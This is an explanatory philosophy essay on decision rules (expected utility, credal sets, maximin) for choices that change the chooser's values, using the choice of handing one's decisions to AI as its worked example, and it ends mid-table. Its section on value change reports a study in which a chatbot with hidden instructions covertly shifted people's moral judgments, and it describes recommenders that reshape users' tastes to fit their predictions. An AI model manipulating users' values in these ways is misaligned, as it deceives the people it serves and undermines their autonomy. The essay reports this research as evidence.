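# Precautionary and maximin decision rules for choices that change the chooser's values

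## What is a choice that changes the chooser's values, and how can its uncertainty be written down?

Most theories of rational choice take a person's values as given. She weighs how much she wants each possible result by how likely it is, and picks the option that does best overall. Some choices don't fit these theories well because they change what she wants. People who have a child, emigrate, join the army or convert to a religion often come to care about different things, and afterwards they judge the choice by standards they did not hold when they made it. Philosophers call these transformative choices. Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about them in 2006 as "big decisions", and L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) started the large literature that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* surveys.

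Decision theorists have several rules for choosing under uncertainty, such as averaging over the possibilities, guarding against the worst one, and excluding any option that threatens unacceptable harm. People mostly use these rules when they are unsure about the world, such as whether a dam will hold. A chooser who is unsure about her own future values can try the same rules, but she first has to write that uncertainty down in a form to which they can be applied.

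### What an experience can do to a person

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, distinguishes two ways an experience can transform a person. An experience is epistemically transformative when it teaches her what that kind of experience is like and she could not have learned this without having it. The stock example is tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit. People who have eaten it compare the smell to dead rats, or say that one either loves it or despises it, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such testimony does not tell a newcomer how she will value the taste. An experience is personally transformative when it changes a core preference, and with it what she cares about or the kind of person she takes herself to be. Eating durian does not do this. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are transformative in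 both ways.

Paul's main everyday example is having a first child. She holds that a childless person cannot know what her attachment to her own child will be like, and that this attachment will also reorder her priorities. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew works through a simpler version. Someone who is thinking of adopting values time with friends above time with family. Adopting would mean more time with family and less with friends, so it is the worse outcome by his present values. If he adopts, though, he will come to value family time more, and adopting will be better by those later values. If he doesn't adopt, his values will stay the same, and not adopting will still be better by them.

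Later approval is therefore weak evidence that a choice was good. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book, Paul imagines a person whose friends have all become vampires and recommend it, but they now judge by a vampire's preferences. A choice can also change people's values in a way that makes them regret it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Cheragh, who has an idea for a great novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that the novel can't meet them, and she will wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

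Some critics doubt that parenthood is as hard to know in advance as Paul claims. Harman, one of the critics whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul answers that such a person may already have undergone the transformation. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli in which people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This finding counts against the claim that we cannot know what is coming, but it has much less bearing on the puzzle about changing values. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, is choosing between the police and a conservation job. She knows that police work will probably make her value conformity more than she does now, but she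 still has to decide whether to choose by her current values or by the ones she would acquire.

Declining the change doesn't avoid the problem. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that deciding to remain childless is just as irrational as deciding to have a child if the decision rests on a projection of what having a child would be like.

### Handing decisions to AI

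Suppose a person is considering whether to let AI systems make most of her decisions, such as what she buys, where her savings go, which job offers she accepts and how she votes. The epistemic half of Paul's definition fits this case fairly well. Would-be parents can ask any number of parents what to expect, but hardly anyone can tell her what it is like to live for decades with most decisions delegated. AI cannot tell her either, if Villiger (2026) is right in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*. A system that forecasts how much she will value an outcome has to generalise from people who have already lived it or from her own past choices, which include nothing like it.

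The personal half needs evidence, since delegation might not change her values. Villiger describes one way it could, which he takes from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. A recommender system can become more accurate by predicting a user's tastes better, or by showing her the same sort of thing until her tastes match the prediction. Another way involves language models, which carry values from their training and from corporate design decisions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (June 2026) warns that users who mistake the output for neutral information may adopt those values without knowing it.

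Two experiments have measured changes in people's values directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift the rating, and four control cases with a neutral chatbot. Where the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and was 6.97 two weeks later. Ratings of the control cases barely moved, and participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The sample is small. The chatbot also argued high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme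 ratings tend to drift in those directions anyway when people are asked again, though Teng and colleagues report checks that exclude this explanation.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking with an AI changes people's priorities when the AI isn't told to persuade them. They had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was prompted to support their reasoning and recommend nothing. The rest read a fixed AI-written text. Relative to the readers, the conversations moved people's stated priorities toward personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI.

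So the lasting shift came from a chatbot that had been instructed to produce one. Ten minutes of conversation is also very different from years of delegation, which might change a person far more through repetition, or might not change her at all. Carel and Kidd (2019) give a reason to take gradual change seriously. They argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences build up gradually, so no single step need look like a transformation.

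The direction of the change is as uncertain as its size. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the possibility that AI assistants could keep values from changing. An assistant that learns only from a user's past preferences gives no weight to her future selves, and it may keep her from experiences that would have helped her grow. Other users may come to resent an AI's influence on their values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in everyday use of language models, gives criteria for identifying conversations in which a user has adopted a value from the AI and later disowns it because of where it came from. A person who delegates broadly to an AI might end up glad of it, little changed, or sorry, and nobody has the data to say how likely each outcome is.

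### Credence, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice with a list of acts, a list of possible states of the world, and the chooser's credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty. If the states are mutually exclusive and cover every case, the chooser's credences in them add up to 1. An outcome is an act together with a state, and a utility function assigns each outcome a number representing how strongly the chooser prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the chooser's credence in the corresponding state.

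Pettigrew illustrates this with a learner driver, four weeks before the test, who can practise or not. Give her some made-up numbers. Her credence that she will pass is 0.8 if she practises and 0.4 if she doesn't. Practising bores her, so she puts a pass with practice at 8 and a pass without it at 10, a failure with practice at 1 and a failure without it at 2. The sums are:

- Practise: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6
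- Don't practise: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

A person who maximises expected utility practises. Her credence in passing depends here on what she does, as it usually will in life.

One standard method of assigning utilities starts by fixing the ends of the scale, say 100 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. For any outcome in between, the person finds the probability at which she would be indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst outcome otherwise. If the probability is 0.3, the middle outcome has a utility of 30.

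The choice of end points is arbitrary, which limits what the numbers mean. Pettigrew compares this to temperature. If Bristol is at 20 degrees Celsius and Irkutsk at 10, Bristol looks twice as hot, but in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50, and the ratio is no longer two. Similarly, it makes no sense to say that a person values one outcome four times as much as another. We can still say that she prefers one outcome to another, or that the gap in value between two outcomes is double the gap between two others, because these comparisons stay the same when the scale changes.

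Theorists disagree about whether credences and utilities are real mental states. Some hold that only preferences are real, and that credences and utilities are a mathematical summary of them. Others, including Pettigrew and Paul, treat credences and utilities as states of mind that a person can consult when deciding. Paul's challenge applies only on the second view, because if credences and utilities merely summarise preferences, a person who prefers parenthood has no separate utilities to consult.

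Someone who deliberates with her utilities won't know some of them if she faces an epistemic transformation. If she faces a personal transformation, she will have more than one utility function and no rule for which to use. In *Transformative experience and decision theory* Pettigrew proposes to treat ignorance of one's own utilities as a kind of ignorance about the world. He imagines a bet on a coin. If it lands heads, he wins a piece of toast with Vegemite, and if it lands tails, he loses £1. He has never tasted Vegemite, so he doesn't know the utility of winning. He therefore splits each state into finer ones, which specify his utility function as well as how the coin lands. Heads is split into states such as "heads, and he has the utility function of someone who loves Vegemite" and "heads, and he has that of someone who loathes it". In each finer heads state, the utility of winning is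 known, because the state specifies the function that assigns it. If his values may also change, each state has to specify a utility function for every moment of his life. To use these finer states, he needs a credence for each.

### Risk, imprecision and unawareness

Everyone agrees that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, and the uncertainty is a known risk. Most questions have no such agreed probability. Pettigrew asks whether Germany or France is more likely to have left the European Union by 2040, and observes that a person may make no judgment either way, which is different from judging the two equally likely. A single probability function cannot represent this lack of judgment, because it must assign one exit a higher probability or assign both the same. Decision theorists instead use a credal set, which is a set of several probability functions. The person counts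 as thinking Germany's exit more likely only if it has the higher probability under every function in the set. If Germany's exit is more probable under one function, France's is more probable under another, and the two are equally probable under a third, she has no opinion about which is more likely.

A person may also not know what the possibilities are. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that this is the best account of Paul's cases. A prospective parent may not have realised that there is a kind of tiredness in which one still functions reasonably well, or that a child's sociability will affect how much she enjoys other people's company. These possibilities have never crossed her mind, which is different from giving them a low probability. She can still suspect that her list of possibilities is incomplete,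 so Steele and Stefánsson add a column headed "??" to her decision table for whatever is missing. They note that other philosophers attribute the difficulty to imprecise probabilities, but reply that being unable to name a probability is too ordinary to explain what is odd about these choices.

That may be right about parenthood, but with delegation to AI a person can easily be in both positions. She cannot say how likely she is to turn against it, and she may do so in ways she has not thought of. A person faces deep uncertainty when the evidence does not fix a single probability for each possibility, or does not reveal all the possibilities. Imprecise probabilities are much easier to put into numbers than unforeseen outcomes, which need separate treatment because a table can list only what someone has foreseen.

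### Doubt about future values as a set of functions

Values can be imprecise too. The gamble method assumes that a person is indifferent at some exact probability, but often there is no such probability. Pettigrew follows decision theorists who represent such a person by a set of utility functions, which he calls her utility representor. She prefers one outcome to another only if every function in the set ranks them that way.

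A single utility function that assigns each outcome a range of numbers loses information about which numbers go together, though it seems simpler than a set of functions. Pettigrew gives an example in which two people rank four outcomes, o1 to o4. Both put o1 at the bottom, with a utility of 0, and o4 at the top, with 1. The first person prefers o3 to o2, and the second is indifferent between them. Neither can say any more than this. Written as ranges, their values are identical: 0 for o1, something between 0 and 1 for each of o2 and o3, and 1 for o4. Yet the first person would pay a little to swap o2 for o3, and the second would pay nothing. Sets of functions preserve this difference. The first person's set contains a function with 0.2 for o2 and 0.4 for o3, and the second person's set does not, because every function in it gives o2 and o3 the same number.

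Using one set of utility functions for a person's present values and a separate set for her future values can also hide how those values change. Suppose two people rank three outcomes in the same order both now and later, but one will come to value the middle outcome more while the other will value it as much as before. Both people get the same present set and the same future set. Pettigrew therefore proposes a set of sequences of utility functions. Each sequence is one possible history of a person's values, with a function for each time, and the set contains every history that fits what is true of her.

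Pettigrew uses his sets for indeterminate values, where no single member is the correct one. For choices like delegation, the sets need a different meaning. A person who wonders what AI will do to her values expects that one of the histories will turn out to be hers but does not know which, so it makes sense for her to have credences about them, as in the Vegemite bet. Steele and Stefánsson speak of candidates for a person's future value function in this sense.

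### The running example: refuse, limit or permit

A chooser can refuse and leave decisions to humans, limit by delegating some decisions to AI on terms she can revoke, or permit by delegating most of them with little prospect of taking them back. Three candidate utility functions describe the values she may end up with. Under u1 she comes to embrace delegation, under u2 her values stay as they are, and under u3 she turns against delegation and cannot go back. All the numbers are invented.

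| Option | u1 (embraces delegation) | u2 (values unchanged) | u3 (turns against it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Limit | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| Permit | 100 | 50 | 0 |

Since u2 is also the function she has today, her possible histories are u2 followed by u1, u2 followed by u2, and u2 followed by u3. The table needs only three columns because the last function identifies each history. By her present values she likes limited delegation best and refusal least, so she does not start out hostile to AI. Limit scores 30 under u3 even though she can revoke the arrangement. One possible reason is that revoking it gives her back her decisions but does not undo having lived under it and been changed by it.

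Ranges would hide which figure goes with which set of values. They would give 45 for refuse, 30 to 70 for limit and 0 to 100 for permit. If the two figures for limit under u1 and u3 were swapped, the ranges would stay the same, but a chooser who turns against delegation would rate the limited kind at 70, far above refusal, instead of 30, well below it.

Her credal set contains three probability functions over the candidates.

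| Probability function | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| p2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| p3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Under p1 she will probably be glad of delegation, but under p3 she will very probably regret it. She believes exactly what p1, p2 and p3 all agree on. She therefore believes that u3 has a probability of at least 0.2 and is at least as likely as u2. She has no opinion on whether she is more likely to embrace delegation than to stay as she is, because p1 makes embracing it more likely, p2 makes it less likely, and p3 makes the two equally likely.

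The example makes two simplifications. The first is that all the numbers share a common scale, so the 100 under u1 can be compared directly with the 0 under u3. Utility theory does not guarantee this, because the zero and unit of each possible self's numbers are arbitrary. Whether anyone can justify a common scale is a separate and hard question.

The other is that her credences do not vary with the option she chooses. The learner driver's credences did vary, and a realistic chooser's would too, because a person who hands over nearly everything is presumably more likely to come to love or hate delegation than a person who hands over nothing. This makes no difference to refusal, which scores 45 under every candidate, but it matters for the other two options. If limited delegation changes people less than broad delegation, then u2 deserves more credence when she limits than when she permits,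 but p1, p2 and p3 each assign u2 the same credence in both cases.

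## What does expected-value reasoning recommend, and is a best guess about future values good enough?

Someone facing a transformative choice seems to lack some of the utilities she needs to calculate an expected utility. In *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, Pettigrew (2017) proposes the fine-graining response, in which each state also specifies the chooser's utilities, as in the Vegemite bet. His fuller example is a decision about whether to apply to adopt a child.

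He begins with two states: the application would succeed, or it would fail. He can't fill in the utility of applying and succeeding, because he has never been a parent. Suppose, though, that it must be −12, 3 or 10. He splits success into three finer states, one for each figure. He then asks parents how they value being parents. In his simplified version 30% put it at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. If he has nothing else to go on, and is certain that the application would succeed, he can take these shares as his credences:

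0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If not applying is worth 0 to him, he shouldn't apply, because although 70% of the parents are glad to be parents, those who dislike it dislike it a lot.

He can do all this without knowing what being a parent is like. He only needs to know how much he would value it, and other people's reports can be evidence about that.

### The sums for refusing, limiting and permitting

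The table for delegating to AI already has this form, since each column is a set of values the chooser may end up with. Under p1, the expected value of permitting is 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 70. The other sums work the same way.

| Option | p1 | p2 | p3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Limit | 60 | 47 | 37 |
| Permit | 70 | 35 | 15 |

With the utilities fixed, how much a person should delegate to AI under expected utility depends entirely on their credences. A person with credences p1 should permit broad delegation, one with p2 should limit it, and one with p3 should refuse it.

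The credences needn't be exact, however. Suppose she is settled on 0.2 for u2, the function she has if her values stay as they are, but is unsure how to divide the remaining 0.8 between embracing delegation and turning against it. Refusing is best if her credence in embracing it is below 0.225, limiting is best from there up to about 0.433, and permitting is best above that. If she can only place that credence between 0.5 and 0.7, she should still permit, but a range of 0.1 to 0.6 doesn't settle the choice because each of the three options is best somewhere within it.

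### How much her present values should count

These sums use only the values she ends up with to evaluate each outcome. But by her current values, limited delegation is best. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes combining the two with the aggregate utility solution. For each state, he takes a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to the outcome, with weights that add up to 1. He then takes the expectation of these averages using her current credences.

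He averages the utilities of a person's successive selves but not their credences, and he explains the difference by comparing the selves to a group. When one member decides for the group, the others have a complaint if she uses only her own utilities. They have no complaint if she uses her own credences after taking account of what they believe, because everyone wants those credences to be accurate.

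If we ignore past selves and give present and final values half the weight each, limiting scores 60, 53.5 and 48.5 under p1, p2 and p3, permitting scores 60, 42.5 and 32.5, and refusing scores 45 under all three. So limiting is best under p2 and p3, and ties with permitting under p1. If her present values get more than half the weight, limiting is best under all three. With weights like these, she wouldn't need to decide which of the three probability functions to believe.

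The right weights are hard to determine. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew considers giving a future self more weight the closer its values are to the chooser's present values. That would let a left-wing voter discount the right-wing self she may become. It would also let someone decide against adopting a child just because parents' values are far from his own, and Pettigrew thinks something is wrong with that reasoning. The person can't appeal instead to the values he would like to have, because adopting would probably change those too.

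The averaging also has a technical fault, in that its recommendation can depend on whether credences are applied before or after averaging. Pettigrew credits this objection to Hild and illustrates it with two friends, Maura and Noni, who can see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, which both value at 0. Maura would value a biopic of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and Noni would value them the other way round. Each is 75% confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each values going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. The average is also 1, so they should go. But if they average their utilities for each kind of film before applying their credences, they get −1 for both kinds and should stay at home. Pettigrew shows that the successive selves of one person can produce the same reversal when her beliefs change along with her values. He accepts that his rule is open to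 the objection, though he thinks he can answer it. For delegation, the verdict could then depend on whether "she turns against it" is treated as one state or several.

### Evidence about values one has never had

So far we have taken the credences as given. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can form credences even about experiences they can't imagine, and describe three sources of evidence they can use.

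People can have evidence about the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. One source is testimony. In one thought experiment, thousands of people have entered a fairground closet that gives everyone an extremely rare experience, and all of them valued it greatly. A newcomer has no idea what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that she will value it. Another source is behaviour. Anyone watching a dog chase seagulls on a beach can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. The third is resemblance to familiar experiences. Someone who has hated every intensely salty food she has tried can expect to hate Vegemite, and a childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some grounds for thinking he would value being a parent.

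Someone deciding about broad delegation has very little of the first two kinds of evidence, because so few people have lived that way for long. Her experience with similar arrangements may help a little more. If she has followed satellite navigation for years, or let an adviser manage her savings, she can remember whether she minded. But these arrangements are narrow, and she can only guess whether being content with them predicts being content with delegating nearly everything.

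Dougherty and colleagues concede that evidence is often too sparse or too messy to yield a precise probability. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No particular number seems right for how confident an onlooker should be that the next object is more toothpaste. They argue that this difficulty has nothing to do with transformation, since everyone knows what toothpaste is like. They also distinguish not knowing what an experience is like from not knowing which experience one will have, and say that decision theory is meant to deal with the second kind of ignorance.

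That seems right as a reply to Paul, but it doesn't give the delegator her credences, because her evidence is sparse whatever the reason. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, is more hopeful about parenthood. He suggests combining statistics about similar people with conversations in which trusted friends explain why having children affected them as it did. Those explanations would let a person judge whether the same thing is likely to happen to her.

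### Choosing by other people's reports

Paul allows that a chooser can form credences in this way but thinks that acting on them would be inauthentic, because the chooser would be relying on statistics about strangers when she should consult herself. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, Paul warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". She compares such a chooser to someone who settles a moral question by deferring to their society's norms.

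Pettigrew thinks that relying on a survey differs from deferring to the majority, because he uses the survey to learn about himself. Suppose he reads that 70% of a large sample from his own population assign a high utility to being a parent, and he sets his credence at 0.7. If he then learned that these people differ drastically from him in everything else they value, he would discard the figure. Someone who was merely deferring to the majority would have no reason to do so. Dougherty and colleagues add that a decision can be first-personal because the chooser imagines the outcome from the inside or because she aims to satisfy her own preferences. They argue that authenticity plausibly requires only the aim.

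These replies are convincing on how to find out what one's values will be, but they are weaker where the values themselves will change, because the survey may help to predict preferences that the chooser now rejects.

Paul proposes that someone deciding whether to have a child should instead ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like, whatever it turns out to be like. Bykvist finds this sensible for tasting durian but frivolous for larger matters, since few people would respect someone who joined a war to find out how fighting feels. He adds that if nobody can know the value of an experience before having it, nobody can know the value of the discovery either. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, argue that Paul's surprising conclusion comes from how she understands transformative experience and what makes experiences valuable. Bykvist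 describes a man whose crystal ball shows how happy he would be as a parent, how his career would go and how his child would fare, but who still can't decide because he doesn't know exactly how it would all feel. Hardly anyone would be undecided for that reason. For delegation, Paul's question becomes whether the chooser is curious to find out who she would become, which leaves out most of what is at stake.

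### Acting on credences that are not knowledge

Sarah Moss objects to these credences for a different reason. She holds that a credence can count as knowledge, and that only credences that do can give someone a reason to act. Suppose that about 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, so a stranger who meets Pettigrew gives him a 0.007 chance of dying. The stranger knows that he is 35 and male, and can't rule out that 35-year-olds or men die at quite different rates. On Moss's view, the stranger's credence therefore isn't knowledge. The same is true of someone who bases his credences on the average parent when he might resemble adoptive parents, gay fathers, or people with his particular circle of friends. He has to act on the strongest thing he does know, which may be only a range of probabilities.

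Pettigrew agrees that credences copied from one survey aren't knowledge, and says they aren't justified either. But he thinks people can do better. Suppose he is moderately anxious and suspects that anxious people value parenthood differently. He doesn't know how differently, so he assigns credences to the various possibilities and averages over them. He thinks the resulting credences are justified because he has taken the alternatives into account, even though he hasn't ruled them out. He thinks requiring knowledge as well would be too demanding. If it were required when the stakes were high, hardly anyone could then act on the belief that rain in the next ten minutes is at least 50% likely, because few people know all the causes of rain.

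The delegator can try this by supposing that p1, p2 and p3 describe three groups of people and that she is equally likely to belong to each. Her averaged credences are then 0.3 for u1, 0.2 for u2 and 0.5 for u3. Limiting scores 48, refusing 45 and permitting 40, so she limits. But Pettigrew assumes that he has background evidence about anxious people, and she has no comparable evidence about which group she is in to support the equal split. If she gave p3 much more weight, she would refuse instead.

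In his last remark on Moss, Pettigrew says that if the evidence justifies a whole set of credence functions, a person may adopt any one of them and use it to maximise expected utility. He means this to show that the orthodox theory is less demanding than its critics think. But if p1, p2 and p3 are all justified, she may permit, limit or refuse, so she still has no guidance about what to do.

### Whether AI advice can fill the gap

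Villiger argues that consulting an AI system for better credences can't make a transformative choice rational, even if the system was trained on far more data than the chooser could ever read, is unbiased, and draws only correct conclusions from that data.

Part of Villiger's argument is about measurement. The zero and the unit of each person's utilities are arbitrary, so knowing that others got a utility of 40 from some outcome is useless to the chooser unless at least two points on their scale can be matched with two points on hers. Villiger thinks no such matching points exist. Verbal ratings, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", are easier to collect, but people may mean different things by them and the steps may not be equal. A system that predicted choices instead of values wouldn't help here, because the people who made the choice didn't know which option was best for them.

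He then turns to personal data. Medical ethicists have proposed a predictor that would read an incapacitated patient's emails and posts to estimate which treatment the patient would want. A similar system might advise a would-be parent by counting how many baby videos she watches. It would still need a generalisation drawn from other people, such as that those who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. A chatbot that imitates her future self wouldn't help either, since it has not lived through the change.

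The argument doesn't rule out rough credences. Villiger himself says that ordinary people can choose rationally with approximate and partly mistaken beliefs. And a forecast based on other people's values can still be evidence about hers, as Pettigrew's reply to Paul shows. If most people very like her had come to regret broad delegation, she should raise her credence in u3, and with cut-offs at 0.225 and 0.433 she wouldn't need to know the exact share. The practical obstacle is that there are too few people to survey.

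The utilities are harder to settle, because a count of regretful people doesn't show how bad the 0 under u3 is compared with the 100 under u1. Villiger also points out that an accurate forecast of a person's future values would not determine how much weight they deserve against her present ones, since that is a normative question. In the example, changing only the weights can move a person with credences p1 from permitting to limiting. She can reasonably use AI to gather evidence, but she can't complete the calculation with evidence alone.

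### When the risk is part of what one values

Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, raises a problem with how the utilities are measured. The gamble method has a person imagine getting an outcome for certain and assumes she values it the same way whether or not it came with a risk.

Mountaineers seem to value reaching the summit of Everest partly because they might have failed. A climber who is asked how much she would value reaching it for certain has to imagine a climb that couldn't go wrong, which is a different experience. Randell thinks that adding "after a dangerous climb" to the description doesn't solve this problem, because she would still be certain to survive the dangers. Randell thinks many transformative experiences are similar. For example, a new teacher in a school full of jaded colleagues can be proud of not becoming jaded herself, but only if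 there was a real risk that she would.

A defender could reply by taking the utilities from people who have been through the change, since their ratings already include whatever the risk was worth to them. Randell answers that such ratings can't have come from the gamble method, so the defender still needs another way to measure utilities. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory is the obvious candidate, but it also keeps the value of an outcome separate from the risk attached to it. Randell mentions another critic, John Collins, who objects that the standard approach doesn't allow for a rational fear of the unknown.

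Randell allows that some transformations involve little risk, and that some risks only make things worse, such as danger to one's child, so it is unclear how many choices the argument affects. Delegation could well be one of them. A person may value running her own life partly because the mistakes would be hers, and she may hate living with the chance of becoming someone she would now disown. Suppose that living with this chance takes 15 points off every outcome of permitting and nothing off the other options. Under p1, permitting then falls from 70 to 55, below limiting at 60. But the deduction should presumably be larger under p3, where the chance of turning against delegation is 0.8, than under p1, where it is 0.2. The same cell of the table would then need a different number for each set of credences. Expected utility theory, as set out here, does not allow this, because it fixes the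 utilities before bringing in the credences.

### A model of delegation in which the chooser's values stay put

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses expected utility to model a human principal's decision about whether to let an AI agent choose for her. She may be unsure how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and which options and problems it can access (its reach).

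An example with boxes shows how accuracy and values trade off. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get 0. If she always opens it, her expected value is 2. Bob, who would decide for her, can first look into another box and rule out one of the three values. If he shared her values, delegating to him would raise her expected value to about 2.33. But an opened box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, with equal chances, so he sometimes opens a box she would want shut or leaves shut one she would want opened. Delegating then gives her an expected value of about 1.92, which is less than 2, so she should decide for herself.

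Universal delegation is much more demanding. It requires that, for every problem in a rich class, the principal expects to do at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding herself. If the two share the same values, a theorem by Dorst and colleagues gives the exact condition, called total trust. Whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that amount too. Herrmann and colleagues extend the result to agents whose values may differ. Their condition is that if the principal would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. This must hold for every pair of acts, because if they disagreed on even one pair, someone could set a problem in which only that pair mattered, and she would do better to decide it herself.

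The condition is much easier to meet for a particular kind of task, or on average over the problems Alice is likely to face. An agent with quite different values can be worth using if it knows more or has better options. Herrmann and colleagues point out that even an agent that tries to minimise Alice's payoffs is worth having if its worst option is better for her than her own best option. This supports limiting more readily than permitting, but it doesn't rule out permitting, because broad delegation can benefit her on average even if she would regret it on some problems.

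The principal's utility function never changes in the model. She may be uncertain about the agent's values, but not about her own. Herrmann and colleagues suggest an extension in which she delegates repeatedly and learns from the results, but she still learns only about the agent. So the model can't represent a person whose values change because she delegates. If years of delegating drew her values toward the agent's, the two would agree on more and more pairs of acts. The agent would then look better aligned without having improved, and she would be no better off by her original values.

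We could repair the model by making its states more fine-grained, so that they include u1, u2 and u3. The principal would then need weights for her present and future values, and credences about which function she will end up with. A rough guess is good enough if every credence she finds reasonable falls on the same side of the cut-offs. The delegator in the example doesn't meet this condition, because p1, p2 and p3 fall on different sides.

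## What follows if the chooser's credences are imprecise?

The delegator could pick one of p1, p2 and p3 and act on it. Many philosophers think she would then be claiming an opinion that her evidence doesn't support, and that she can rationally keep all three. If she keeps all three, each option has several expected utilities instead of one, so she needs another way to choose.

### When the evidence supports no exact credence

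A person can have very little evidence and still have a precise credence. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the example of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has looked into it, but everyone should be very close to 50% confident that it was. In another of Elga's examples, a stranger pulls toothpaste and a jellyfish out of a bag, and the question is how likely the next item is to be toothpaste. This case has no symmetry like the one between even and odd. A natural reply is to give a range, such as 10% to 80%, and unlimited computing power wouldn't help anyone narrow it. Isaac Levi, who developed one of the main theories of imprecise credence, wrote that an exact number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" in cases like this.

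The delegator's evidence is more like the bag than the births. Credences can also be imprecise when evidence is plentiful but conflicting. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes someone who wonders whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might allow less careful developers to take the lead. After a lot of thought, this person can't say which effect is more likely, but doesn't find them equally likely either.

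A small piece of new evidence can affect these two attitudes differently. Suppose an open letter supporting the pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. Someone who thought the two effects exactly equally likely should now lean towards the pause. Someone with no opinion can adjust every probability function in their set a little and still have no opinion. Similarly, hearing from one more acquaintance who is happy with broad delegation shouldn't settle the matter for the delegator.

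Utilities can be imprecise for similar reasons. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich considers a graduate who can't put exact numbers on her chances in medical school or on the appeal of life as a doctor. He argues that if a utility is imprecise because she lacks experience, thinking harder won't make it precise. But he assumes that choosing an option doesn't change the chooser's utilities, so his account covers the graduate's ignorance of what a doctor's life is like but not the possibility that medicine will change what she wants.

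### Rules for choosing with a credal set

An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability function in the credal set. A chooser who uses only this test may take any E-admissible option.

Maximality is more lenient. It excludes an option only when some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every function in the set. Suppose limited delegation were worth 10 points less under each of the three functions, so that it scored 50 under p1, 37 under p2 and 27 under p3. Permitting would do better under p1, refusing would do better under p3, and limiting would not come first under any weighted average of the three functions. Limiting would therefore not be E-admissible, but maximality would still allow it because neither of the other options beats it under all three functions. E-admissibility can thus exclude a compromise that a cautious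 person might want to keep.

Gamma-maximin usually permits only one option. The chooser finds each option's lowest expected utility across her set of probability functions and takes the option for which it is highest. She still uses probabilities, because she compares expected utilities rather than worst outcomes.

Under Levi's rule, the chooser first keeps only the E-admissible options, then applies a second test to them. Elga notes that this test depends on her own value judgments. If she cares most about avoiding the worst, she compares the options' security levels and takes the one whose worst outcome is least bad.

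Levi also requires the credal set to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. This can affect which options are E-admissible. Permitting is best under p1 and refusing is best under p3, so limiting would not be E-admissible if her set held only these two functions. A convex set also contains their equal-weighted average, under which limiting is best, with an expected utility of 48.5 compared with 45 for refusing and 42.5 for permitting. Convexity makes no difference to gamma-maximin, because an average of two expected utilities can't be lower than both.

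### Refusing, limiting and permitting under wider sets

We can compare what she should do as her credal set grows. A set "spanned by" the named functions contains those functions and all their weighted averages.

| Credal set | E-admissible options | Lowest expected utility (refuse, limit, permit) | Levi's rule | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 alone | Permit | 45, 60, 70 | Permit | Permit |
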